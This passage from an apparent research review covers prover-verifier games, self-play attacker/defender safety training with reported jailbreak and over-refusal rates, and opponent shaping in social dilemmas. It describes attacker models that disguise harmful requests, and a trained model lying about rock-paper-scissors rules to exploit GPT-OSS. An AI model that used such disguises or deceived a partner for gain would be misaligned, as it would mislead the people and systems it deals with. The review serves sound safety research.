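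More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for usefulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first. Accuracy and legibility can therefore go together, at least across models from different developers. Roytburg and colleagues used only problems that all the large models had solved, so they measured how well correct reasoning helps a weaker reader, not whether that reader would notice a deception.

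### Letting the verifier ask questions

In the experiments so far, the prover sends one message and the verifier can't reply. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, treat this as one protocol among many. Their framework describes a protocol by its players, the channels between them, and who may write in each channel at each step. This lets them compare the one-message game with debate and with new protocols of their own, assuming ideal players:

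| Protocol | Provers | Can the verifier ask questions? | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message (Anil and colleagues) | One | No | NP |
| Debate | Two, opposed | No | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Yes | PSPACE |
| Two-prover version | Two, on the same side | Yes, separately | NEXP |

A verifier that can question a single prover over several rounds can thus handle the same class of questions as a debate. With two provers who can't talk to each other, the verifier can cross-examine them, which extends this to NEXP, the class of questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. Hammond and Adam-Day also design versions in which the verifier learns only the answer, which could make it harder to copy a model by questioning it.

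They show that the match between equilibria and good tests in Anil's analysis can fail without restrictions on the players' strategies, such as requiring that the prover never randomise. In their own protocol, the players' losses depend on the worst case instead of the average, and a prover and verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are at an approximate equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy first. However, training can only sample cases, and their experiments did not use the more advanced methods they propose for handling worst cases or finding such an equilibrium.

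Hammond and Adam-Day's toy task was to decide whether two graphs of about ten points have the same structure. A simple strategy is to pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to classify the graphs almost perfectly, and the prover helped most when the verifier was too small to solve the task alone. The other protocols showed no improvement. The verifier can't ask questions in the one-message game, and Hammond and Adam-Day explain that the strategy is harder to learn with two provers, even when the verifier may question them. The task suits the single-prover protocol so well that these results are weak evidence about the other protocols in general.

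The second task was closer to practical use. GPT-4o provers helped a GPT-4o-mini verifier decide whether Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs contained a deliberately inserted bug, which typically changed about seven characters. The researchers fine-tuned both models over eight rounds, using only conversations in which the verifier reached the right verdict.

All the protocols did modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The two question-asking protocols improved the most, by around 11%. The two-prover version also had the fewest programs on which the verifier was wrong in all ten attempts, a rough measure of worst-case performance.

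Part of this 11% gain may come from comparison with a poorly trained baseline, the verifier working alone. That verifier rejected too many programs at first, and training it only on its correct verdicts made it reject even more. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true answers during training, its accuracy rose sharply, while the protocols' average accuracy changed little and sometimes fell. Worst-case performance improved under every protocol, especially debate.

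### Training the verifier to help the prover

Later work often trains the two models together to get more correct answers, without a deceptive prover. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates reinforcement learning between a generator and a verifier that comments on each step of a solution. The verifier's reward depends on whether it judges the final outcome correctly, and its comments help set the generator's reward. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) favors training both because a verifier that learns only from a fixed generator's poor solutions may overfit to them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that rewarding a model only for checking its own work improves its solutions about as much as ordinary training on answers.

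Learning to check can therefore improve accuracy, so the legibility tax seems less like a necessary result of verification. But these verifiers were not trained to resist deception. Anil's cooperative verifier had no defence against a deceptive prover. Tango's verifier learns to reject a generator's ordinary mistakes, but that is no substitute for training against deliberate attempts to fool it.

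### From toy tasks to language models

The benefit of training against a deceptive prover carried over to language models better than Anil's other results, though in a weaker form. Anil's toy verifiers withstood almost every attack, while Kirchner and colleagues could show only that successful attacks on their language-model verifiers took longer to find. They describe their set of attacks as far from complete.

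The order of commitment carried over more loosely. Kirchner's rounds resemble a game in which the verifier commits first, because it stays fixed while the prover looks for its best reply. A real first mover would choose its test by considering every possible reply, but this verifier learns only from the tricks that earlier provers found. Hammond and Adam-Day recommend that the player who commits first should learn more slowly, yet even in Anil's bit experiment the verifier received five updates for each update to the prover.

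The language models did not have to invent a way of proving things, unlike the players in the image task, who invented one using coordinates. Kirchner's prover started from human-written mathematics, which may be part of why people could still follow its solutions. All of these experiments depended on known answers, and Kim and Lee gave the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it could avoid it. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a prover trained on a wide range of problems with known answers would still write legible solutions to questions nobody can grade, but they trained on only one dataset and did not test this.

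## Attacker and defender models trained together

Kirchner's sneaky prover looked for wrong solutions that a verifier would accept, and the verifier then learned from them. Developers can use a similar method to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. An attacker model rewrites a harmful request to disguise its purpose, and a defender model answers it. A safety classifier (a model that labels harmful text) then scores the exchange, taking the place of the answer key.

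A defender scored only on avoiding harmful answers could win every round by refusing everything, so designers mix in harmless requests and count needless refusals as losses. A low rate of harmful answers means little without the rate of needless refusals.

### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a method that trains a single model to play both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The attacker rewrites plain requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious. The attacker and defender each reason privately before writing.

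The classifier decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. If harm and refusal each count for one point, the defender's reward is:

| Request | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −2 |
| Harmless | Harmless, and not a refusal | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |
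| Harmless | Harmful | 0 |

The attacker receives the negative of this reward. It also receives a reward for keeping the original request's intent, and both players receive one for following the required format.

None of these labels measures whether an answer is useful. When Qwen2.5 14B trained on the game alone, its win rate against GPT-4o on a test of everyday instructions fell from 37% to 21%. Liu and colleagues therefore added supervised training on the model's own earlier answers to ordinary requests. The win rate recovered to 38%, but some of the safety gain disappeared. The model gave harmful answers to 37% of disguised requests with the extra training, compared with 27% without it.

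The full method had these effects on three models (before → after):

| Model | Harmful answers to disguised requests | Harmful answers to plain requests | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 2.7% → 0.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 2.2% → 0.0% | 99.2% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 6.3% → 0.3% | 98.4% → 93.6% |

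In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025), one of the paper's senior authors, describes the result as 95% safer than reinforcement learning from human feedback. That figure matches Llama's improvement on plain requests, which it rarely answered harmfully to begin with. The average improvement across nine tests of harmful requests was 33% to 45%, depending on the model.

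Attacks that adapt to the defender over several turns remained effective. One such method succeeded against the 7B Qwen model 88% of the time before training and 80% afterwards. For the 14B model, the rate fell from 76% to 66%.

### Compared with a fixed set of requests

To find out whether the attacker was worth having, Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on a fixed set of requests. Both versions in this table include the extra supervised training, and the figures are rates of harmful answers:

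| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed set | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed set | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

WildJailbreak is a large collection of plain and disguised requests. DAN is a set of prompts that tell a model to act as if it had no rules. Self-play did better on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training, but not on DAN. Without the supervised training, the Qwen models gained more from self-play, including on DAN, though they were much worse at following everyday instructions.

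The comparison probably overstates the advantage of self-play even on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues describe a training set of plain requests that only the attacker disguises, so the defender in the fixed-set version seems never to have trained on disguised requests. Its weaker results may be due to the lack of disguised requests rather than the lack of an attacker that keeps learning. A better baseline would use a fixed set of disguised requests or a frozen attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) compares self-play with frozen attackers, in a system where one attacker trains against several defenders at once, and concludes that self-play is the most scalable way to make models more robust.

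Self-play took only about 45% longer than training on the fixed set and needed no extra memory, because both roles share one network.

### Does the attacker keep finding new attacks?

An attacker that trains against a frozen defender can find one tactic that works and keep using it. If the defender is learning too, that tactic soon stops earning reward, which should push the attacker to try others.

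Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each kind of training into 35 known tactics. When the attacker was trained against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 30%. They also calculated an effective number of tactics, $2^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the tactic distribution in bits. This number equals the count of tactics used if the attacker uses them all equally often, and is lower if it uses some more than others. It was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the frozen defender.

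Training both sides doesn't guarantee varied attacks, though. In Liu's own experiments, attacks were least varied when the self-play models did not reason in private first. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained separate attacker and defender models with GRPO. Their attacker settled on a narrow range of approaches even though the defender was also learning. Two methods that encourage varied wording did not fix this, and the team suggests rewarding new strategies directly.

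### The theorem behind "provably robust"

Liu and colleagues prove their safety theorem for a simplified version of the game:

$$\min_{\pi_A} \max_{\pi_D} \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_A, y_D)\,]$$

The attacker's policy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, and the defender's policy $\pi_D$ produces an answer $y_D$. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a plain refusal. By the theorem, at a Nash equilibrium the defender's answer to every prompt has a reward of at least 0, so it is safe.

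The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and limit the defender's reward to −1, so the attacker's equilibrium policy must also leave the defender with −1 or less. But the defender could then switch to refusing everything and get at least 0. At an equilibrium neither player can gain by switching, so no such prompt exists.

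A defender that refused every request would also satisfy the theorem's conclusion, so the theorem does not limit needless refusals. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and Jaques likewise makes the guarantee conditional on the game converging. Late in training, the defender won nearly every round on harm against its own attacker, but the trained 7B model still gave harmful answers to almost half of the disguised WildJailbreak requests. At an equilibrium over all possible prompts, the attacker would have switched to prompts like those.

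The theorem's "every prompt" covers only prompts the attacker can send. In Liu's game, the attacker sends one message and must preserve the intent of the original request. Attacks spread over several turns fall outside the game, so even perfect play would give no guarantee against them. In practice the range is even narrower, because the defender learns only from the prompts used in training, of which half are plain requests and half are the attacker's rewrites.

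"Safe" also means safe according to the classifier. If the classifier misses some kind of harm, a defender can produce it at equilibrium without losing reward. The training reward leaves another gap because, with equal weights, a harmful answer to a request that the classifier labels harmless scores 0, which would count as safe under the theorem.

Liu and colleagues checked for judge hacking by training the 7B model with a different classifier, Qwen3Guard, and scoring it with the original one, WildGuard. The resulting model did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than the model trained with WildGuard. The gains therefore don't come from the quirks of a single classifier, though both classifiers could miss the same harms.

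In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds only on average. The proof treats the defender's answer to a prompt as fixed, but a language model samples its answers. A defender that answered a prompt perfectly half the time and harmfully the other half would average 0 and so meet the theorem's bound.

Wen and colleagues prove a stronger result for a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender responds as well as possible to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. If every prompt has a safe fallback answer, the defender then never gives an unsafe one. But the result assumes that the defender already responds as well as possible, which is most of what training is supposed to achieve. They say that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and defender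 in turn.

### Shared weights and zero-sum rewards

Using one model for both roles may also weaken the attacker. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 25% of requests to write attacks, while the Qwen models refused about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Llama's tendency to refuse too much, which affects the attacker because both roles share the same weights. The final model also retains the attacker's skills, so they recommend extra safeguards against misuse.

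Wen and colleagues argue that shared weights inevitably cause conflict, because the attacker and defender roles push the same parameters in opposite directions. Little direct evidence supports this so far. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) compares the directions of the two updates on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). It presents one measurement of −0.005 (z = −1.04) as a conflict, but this is too close to zero to rule out chance.

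Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, use separate attacker and defender models and reject the zero-sum reward. Under that reward, the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, so it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker instead earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, so it has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other.

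Bullwinkel and colleagues compare these methods on Qwen2.5 7B. They took the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame from the AdvGame paper:

| Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
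| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

The table's results for Self-RedTeam are less favourable than Liu and colleagues' own on DAN and XSTest, but somewhat better on WildJailbreak. Liu and colleagues report that harmful answers on DAN fell to 22.2%, and that the model answered 96.0% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest. The table's figures come from the developers of a competing method, and differences in the checkpoint or test settings could explain part of the disagreement. Still, the claim that self-play barely increases needless refusals is uncertain until independent researchers repeat the training.

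No method in the table is best on every measure. AdvGame gives the fewest harmful answers but declines almost a fifth of XSTest's harmless requests. The model trained by Bullwinkel and colleagues does much better on XSTest but declines more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests than any other, so even the ranking on needless refusals depends on the test.

Training against a stronger attacker also made the defender safer. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the 14B attacker with a 7B one, the defender gave harmful answers to 31.7% of WildJailbreak's disguised requests instead of 21.2%. Starting with an untrained attacker made the defender less safe too, because it easily deflected the weak attacks and learned little from them.

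### A cooperative alternative

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, a method developed at Meta that has no attacker. A conversation agent drafts an answer, and a feedback agent labels the draft as unsafe, needlessly refusing, or neither. If the feedback agent finds a problem, it writes advice and the conversation agent revises the answer. Both agents start from Llama 3.1 8B but have separate weights, and users benefit from both agents.

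An answer earns the conversation agent 1 point if a language-model judge finds it neither unsafe nor a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback agent's reward is

$$R = \alpha\,(r_1 - r_0)\,L + \lambda L + \gamma F$$

where $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the conversation agent's rewards before and after the advice. $L$ is 1 if the feedback agent's labels match the judge's, and $F$ is 1 if its output has the right format. The constants $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the weight of each part. The feedback agent trains alone at first, and then both agents train together with $\lambda$ set to 0.

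The difference $r_1 - r_0$ is meant to reward advice that helps and penalise advice that does harm, but the penalty never takes effect. If the feedback agent wrongly criticises a good answer, $L$ is 0 and cancels the penalty. If its labels are right, it gives advice only on bad answers, where $r_0$ is 0 and the difference cannot be negative. Bad advice therefore gets a reward of 0 instead of $-1$. Training still discourages bad advice because it compares each reward with the batch average.

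The results below average three tests of harmful requests and two of harmless ones:

| Method | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Untrained, with a filter that blocks unsafe text | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Conversation agent trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| Both agents, untrained | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Untrained, with advice based on the judge's labels | 7.0% | 16.6% |
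| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |

Most of the drop in needless refusals comes from ordinary training with a reward that penalises them. Adding the feedback agent lowers the needless-refusal rate by only one more percentage point, but it cuts unsafe answers by about two thirds. On FORTRESS, a test that supplied no training prompts, the untrained model refused 6.0% of harmless requests and WaltzRL refused 5.4%.

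The content of the advice also matters. When the conversation agent received only a stock sentence based on the judge's labels, it still refused many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs reasons before it will answer a request that looks risky.

### Competition or cooperation

In Self-RedTeam, the attacker produces new disguises throughout training, and only one model has to run after training. WaltzRL trains on a fixed collection of attacks, but its feedback agent adds a second check at answer time, so an attack has to get past both agents. The feedback agent intervened on 6.7% of everyday requests and on fewer than half of the difficult ones, which limits the extra computation. Zhang and colleagues tested the pair on fixed sets of attacks, so it is unknown how well it would resist an attacker trained to fool both agents. The two designs could be combined by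 training an attacker against the pair.

The published results don't show which design is safer. Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on disguised WildJailbreak requests, but before training, Liu and colleagues measured 67.5% harmful answers and Zhang and colleagues only 39.0%, so their test conditions must differ. Self-RedTeam reduced its starting rate by 68% and WaltzRL by 88%. Training the conversation agent alone on WaltzRL's fixed attacks reduced the rate by 66%, almost as much as Self-RedTeam's self-play. The comparison is rough, but it adds to the doubt about Liu's baseline, because WaltzRL's fixed training attacks were already disguised.

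Both designs also depend on a fixed evaluator to judge what is harmful. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the evaluator along with the attacker and defender, using almost no human labels, and reports safety gains of 10–30% for the defender. Training the evaluator might correct some of its mistakes, but with few human labels it is harder to tell whether it is getting better at recognising harm or its judgments are just shifting with the models it scores.

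## Social dilemmas: training language models to reciprocate

In the attacker and defender games, the two models had either opposite goals or the same one. Agents that work for different people usually have some shared interests and some conflicting ones, as when two assistants negotiate a price for their owners. Social dilemmas are the simplest games with this mix of interests. The rules fix the rewards, so there is no judge to fool, and any bad outcome comes from what the agents learn to do to each other.

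### Why naive learners defect

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of agents on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's policy was just five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player lost 1 point per round if both cooperated and 2 points if both defected.

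After 50 runs of naive training, the agents averaged −1.98 points per round, which means they defected almost all the time. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trace this finding to 1996 experiments by Sandholm and Crites, which used a different learning method.

Early in training, neither agent's moves depend much on what the other has just done. Defecting against such a partner earns more in every round, so updates push both agents towards defection. Once both always defect, they are at an equilibrium. Both would earn more if one played tit-for-tat and the other learned to respond to it, but a naive update doesn't account for the partner's learning.

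### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, takes the partner's next update into account. This was the first example of opponent shaping. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two agents' weights and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. A naive agent changes $\theta^1$ to increase $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$. A LOLA agent instead increases $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, its return after the other agent has taken one naive learning step. Its update is approximately

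$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two agents' step sizes. The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ measures how changes in the other agent's weights would affect the first agent's return. The matrix $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ measures how changes in the first agent's weights would redirect the other agent's next step.

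Suppose the first agent becomes a little more likely to reciprocate cooperation. The second agent now earns more by cooperating, so its next update makes it cooperate more, which raises the first agent's return. The second term accounts for this indirect gain.

Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points per round, close to the −1 they would get by always cooperating, and mostly played tit-for-tat. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had not built the strategy in. The average was −1.17 when returns were estimated from sampled games instead of calculated exactly.

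Foerster and colleagues also tried a grid game in which an agent earns a point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive agents took whatever coins they could reach. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents collected were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer the other agent's policy from its moves.

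The matrix has one entry for every pair of weights. With five probabilities per agent that makes 25 entries, but two language models with 7 billion weights each would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$. Piche and colleagues therefore consider LOLA impractical for language models. Software can calculate the product in the second term without writing out the whole matrix, but LOLA also needs the other agent's weights, or a good estimate of them. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) point out in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* that estimates of the second derivatives in the matrix are noisy.

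### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a way to shape a partner's behaviour with less computation. They assume that the other agent is learning to maximise its return and favours actions with higher expected returns. The first agent can then influence the other's choices by changing the expected returns of those actions, without simulating a learning step.

Their derivation ends with a small change to the ordinary policy gradient. The first agent's advantage at step $t$ becomes

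$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\,\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)\,A^2_t$$

- $A^1_t$ is the first agent's own advantage, as in naive training.
- The sum adds up its earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for the first agent.
- $A^2_t$ is the other agent's advantage at this step, which is positive if the current moves work out well for it.
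- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the added term. With $\beta = 0$, the method is naive training.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the weight is 1. The first agent's only earlier advantage was 2, one step ago, and its current action gives the other agent an advantage of 1. The sum is $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$, and the added term is $0.9 \times 1.8 \times 1 = 1.62$. If the earlier advantage had been −2, the added term would be −1.62.

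Suppose the current action is a favour that lowers the first agent's own reward, so its own advantage is −1. Naive training would discourage the favour in both cases. With the added term, the total is +0.62 after the good experience and −2.62 after the bad one, so training encourages favours after good experiences and discourages them after bad ones. If an action hurts the other agent, the added term changes sign, and a bad experience makes that action more likely. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although the formula contains no rule about copying moves.

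Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain conditions. They also prove that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, and present this as a guarantee of stability. But mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term doesn't help two agents that already always defect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, small networks trained this way learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested a game in which seven agents harvest apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a greedy reference agent scores 1, their agent scored 1.63 and the next best method 0.94. However, they chose the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two players, in which the added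 term sums the advantages of all the other players.

### Three games for language models

Unlike small networks, which start with no learned behavior, language models have already learned from human text and then from training to be helpful. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews studies in which language models played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma without further training. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical human player, but GPT-4 never cooperated again after its opponent defected once. If such cooperative tendencies persisted through reinforcement learning, opponent shaping might be unnecessary.

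Piche and colleagues tested this with three ten-round games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with its name removed and the moves relabelled A and B, so that a model can't recall the textbook answer.

In the second game, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both can see all the values. The players state at the same time how much of each item they want. If there are $q$ of an item, and the players ask for $p_a$ and $p_b$, the first player gets

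$$\frac{q\,p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)}$$

When the requests exceed the supply, each player thus gets a share in proportion to its request.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Each round, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They each send one message, in which they can say anything, and then simultaneously request a number of coins. The players see both hands and both requests before the next round, so each can tell whether the other lied.

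If the players tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all ten coins, that player earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Each holds the winning hand equally often, so each averages 50 per round. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5. To earn the higher average, a player with the losing hand must give up coins now and trust the other to do the same later.

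### Greedy agents from every model family

Piche and colleagues first ran naive self-play with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every family ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models cooperated somewhat at first but stopped during training. In the other two games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before they became greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight from poor play to greedy play.

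In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. Lying would not have helped them, since a greedy partner asks for everything regardless of the message it receives.

Each copy learned to increase its own payoff, although nobody had instructed the models to be selfish and the reward did not favour harming the partner. Cooperative habits from earlier training evidently did not prevent this, though it is not known whether they would last longer in much larger models.

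### What the added term changed

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with Advantage Alignment. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, its average payoff was about 2.96. Agents trained the same way but without the alignment term earned 1.0, the payoff for mutual defection. The aligned agents learned to play much like tit-for-tat.

A simpler way to get cooperation is to reward each agent for the total payoff of both players. The table compares all three methods in Trust-and-Split:

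| Training | Payoff with a copy of itself | Payoff against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the summed reward did best together but lost heavily to a greedy agent, because nothing in their training taught them to stop cooperating. The aligned agents earned somewhat less together but lost only slightly to greedy agents, who earned barely more than they would have from each other.

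A developer might also just tell a model to play tit-for-tat. Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model detailed instructions for each game. The instructions worked in the prisoner's dilemma, where the model only had to copy its opponent's last move. They did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games, where the model first had to work out what counts as a defection.

### Exploiting a larger model

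Piche and colleagues next trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win at the larger one's expense. One of its tactics was to misstate the rules of rock-paper-scissors. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, that the coins were therefore worth more to itself, and that GPT-OSS should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS accepted, and in one transcript its reasoning dealt with the arithmetic without considering whether its partner might be lying. A single run against GPT-5 nano gave a similar result.

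When the same kind of agent was trained against a frozen aligned agent, however, the learner could not exploit its partner. It ended up cooperating, since that earned the most against a partner that retaliates.

These two tests don't show that the aligned agent is better at negotiating in general. It had trained on this game, while GPT-OSS had not, and Piche and colleagues set both OpenAI models to low reasoning effort. With more reasoning, a model might well notice that scissors don't beat rock. Resisting exploitation is also easy on its own, because an agent that always asks for every coin can't be persuaded to give any up. It is more impressive that the aligned agent resisted exploitation and still taught its partner to cooperate.

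### Failed runs

Two of the eight aligned runs in Trust-and-Split became greedy. If those two earned the 27.5 usual for greedy runs, the other six averaged about 46, so the 41.6 in the table averages six runs that cooperated almost fully with two that failed completely. Two runs also stayed greedy in the item-splitting game, and one was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma.

Piche and colleagues link the failures to a technical fault. The software that generated the text and the software that trained the model began to assign different probabilities to the same words. This mismatch produced poor updates, and the models drifted away from normal language and stopped following the required format. This explanation is more encouraging than a basic flaw in the method, because better engineering might fix the fault. Still, developers would find it hard to rely on a training method that fails a quarter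 of the time.

The method also did not work when Piche and colleagues tried it on another model family. They ran Olmo3 7B Instruct on Trust-and-Split three times with the settings they had used for Qwen. In all three runs, its outputs became increasingly random after about 400 steps, and then malformed. They had not tuned the settings for Olmo, so this may only show that the settings don't transfer. The models were also sensitive to the format the prompt specified for their moves.

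The weight $\beta$ must also be tuned. If it is too small, agents still learn to be greedy, but if it is too large, the added term dominates, and an agent can increase that term by doing badly, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably prevented greed, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in the item-splitting game and 2 in Trust-and-Split. In a new situation, a developer would have to find the right value without knowing in advance what good cooperation looks like.

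### What each component contributed

Besides the alignment term, the training used a buffer of old copies and the group baseline that the background section described. In half of the games, the agent's opponent came from the buffer. Storing many old copies took little space, because training changed only a small set of added weights. Piche and colleagues removed one component at a time and ran each version with three seeds:

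| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Item splitting | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |

Only the alignment term mattered in every game. Without the buffer, the agents became greedy at item splitting, perhaps because agents that play only against their latest copies can all gradually become greedy together. In Trust-and-Split, the buffer made no clear difference. The three runs without it all scored close to 42, while those with it varied widely.

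In Trust-and-Split, where payoffs depend on which hands the players draw, the models learned only with the group baseline. The baseline has no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no chance events.

### ShapeLLM: shaping as exploitation

Garcia Segura and colleagues' method, ShapeLLM, needs no formula for the partner's learning. It builds on earlier methods that let an agent play through many of its partner's updates and rewarded it for the total. One language model, the shaper, plays five episodes of twenty rounds each with another, the naive learner. The naive learner updates after every episode, while the shaper updates only after all five, to increase its return over the whole series. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far, which gives it indirect information about how the other model is changing.

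In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where the highest payoff is 4 instead of 5, two naive learners ended up defecting and earned 1.00 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner earned 0.10. The shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep its partner cooperating, then gradually defected more, until the partner was cooperating almost every time for almost no payoff.

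This outcome is not an equilibrium, because the partner could earn at least 1 by always defecting. A policy that cooperates almost every time rarely tries anything else, which may be why the learner did not discover this during training. Giving a naive learner more information about earlier rounds did not produce the same effect in the prisoner's dilemma, so the advantage came from optimising across the partner's updates.

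The same algorithm can produce cooperation when the payoffs favour it. In the stag hunt, two players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer for a player who doubts the other. Pairs of naive learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30, whereas a shaper and its partner earned 3.96 each. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation was worth 6 to the shaper. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86.

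When they rewarded the shaper for the sum of both payoffs instead, the game favoured an outcome in which the shaper always cooperates while its partner defects. Piche and colleagues found the same weakness in agents trained on summed rewards.

All of these experiments used one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and every move was a single token such as "C" or "D". The shaper could influence its partner only through its moves. Conversation could make shaping easier, as the lies told to GPT-OSS suggest, but it could also let the partner ask why the shaper keeps defecting.

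### Cooperation through varied partners

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that agents may learn to cooperate without any special shaping method. They trained small sequence models on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against simple fixed strategies, drawn at random from all possible sets of five cooperation probabilities. The agents were not told whom they were playing and had to infer this from the moves.

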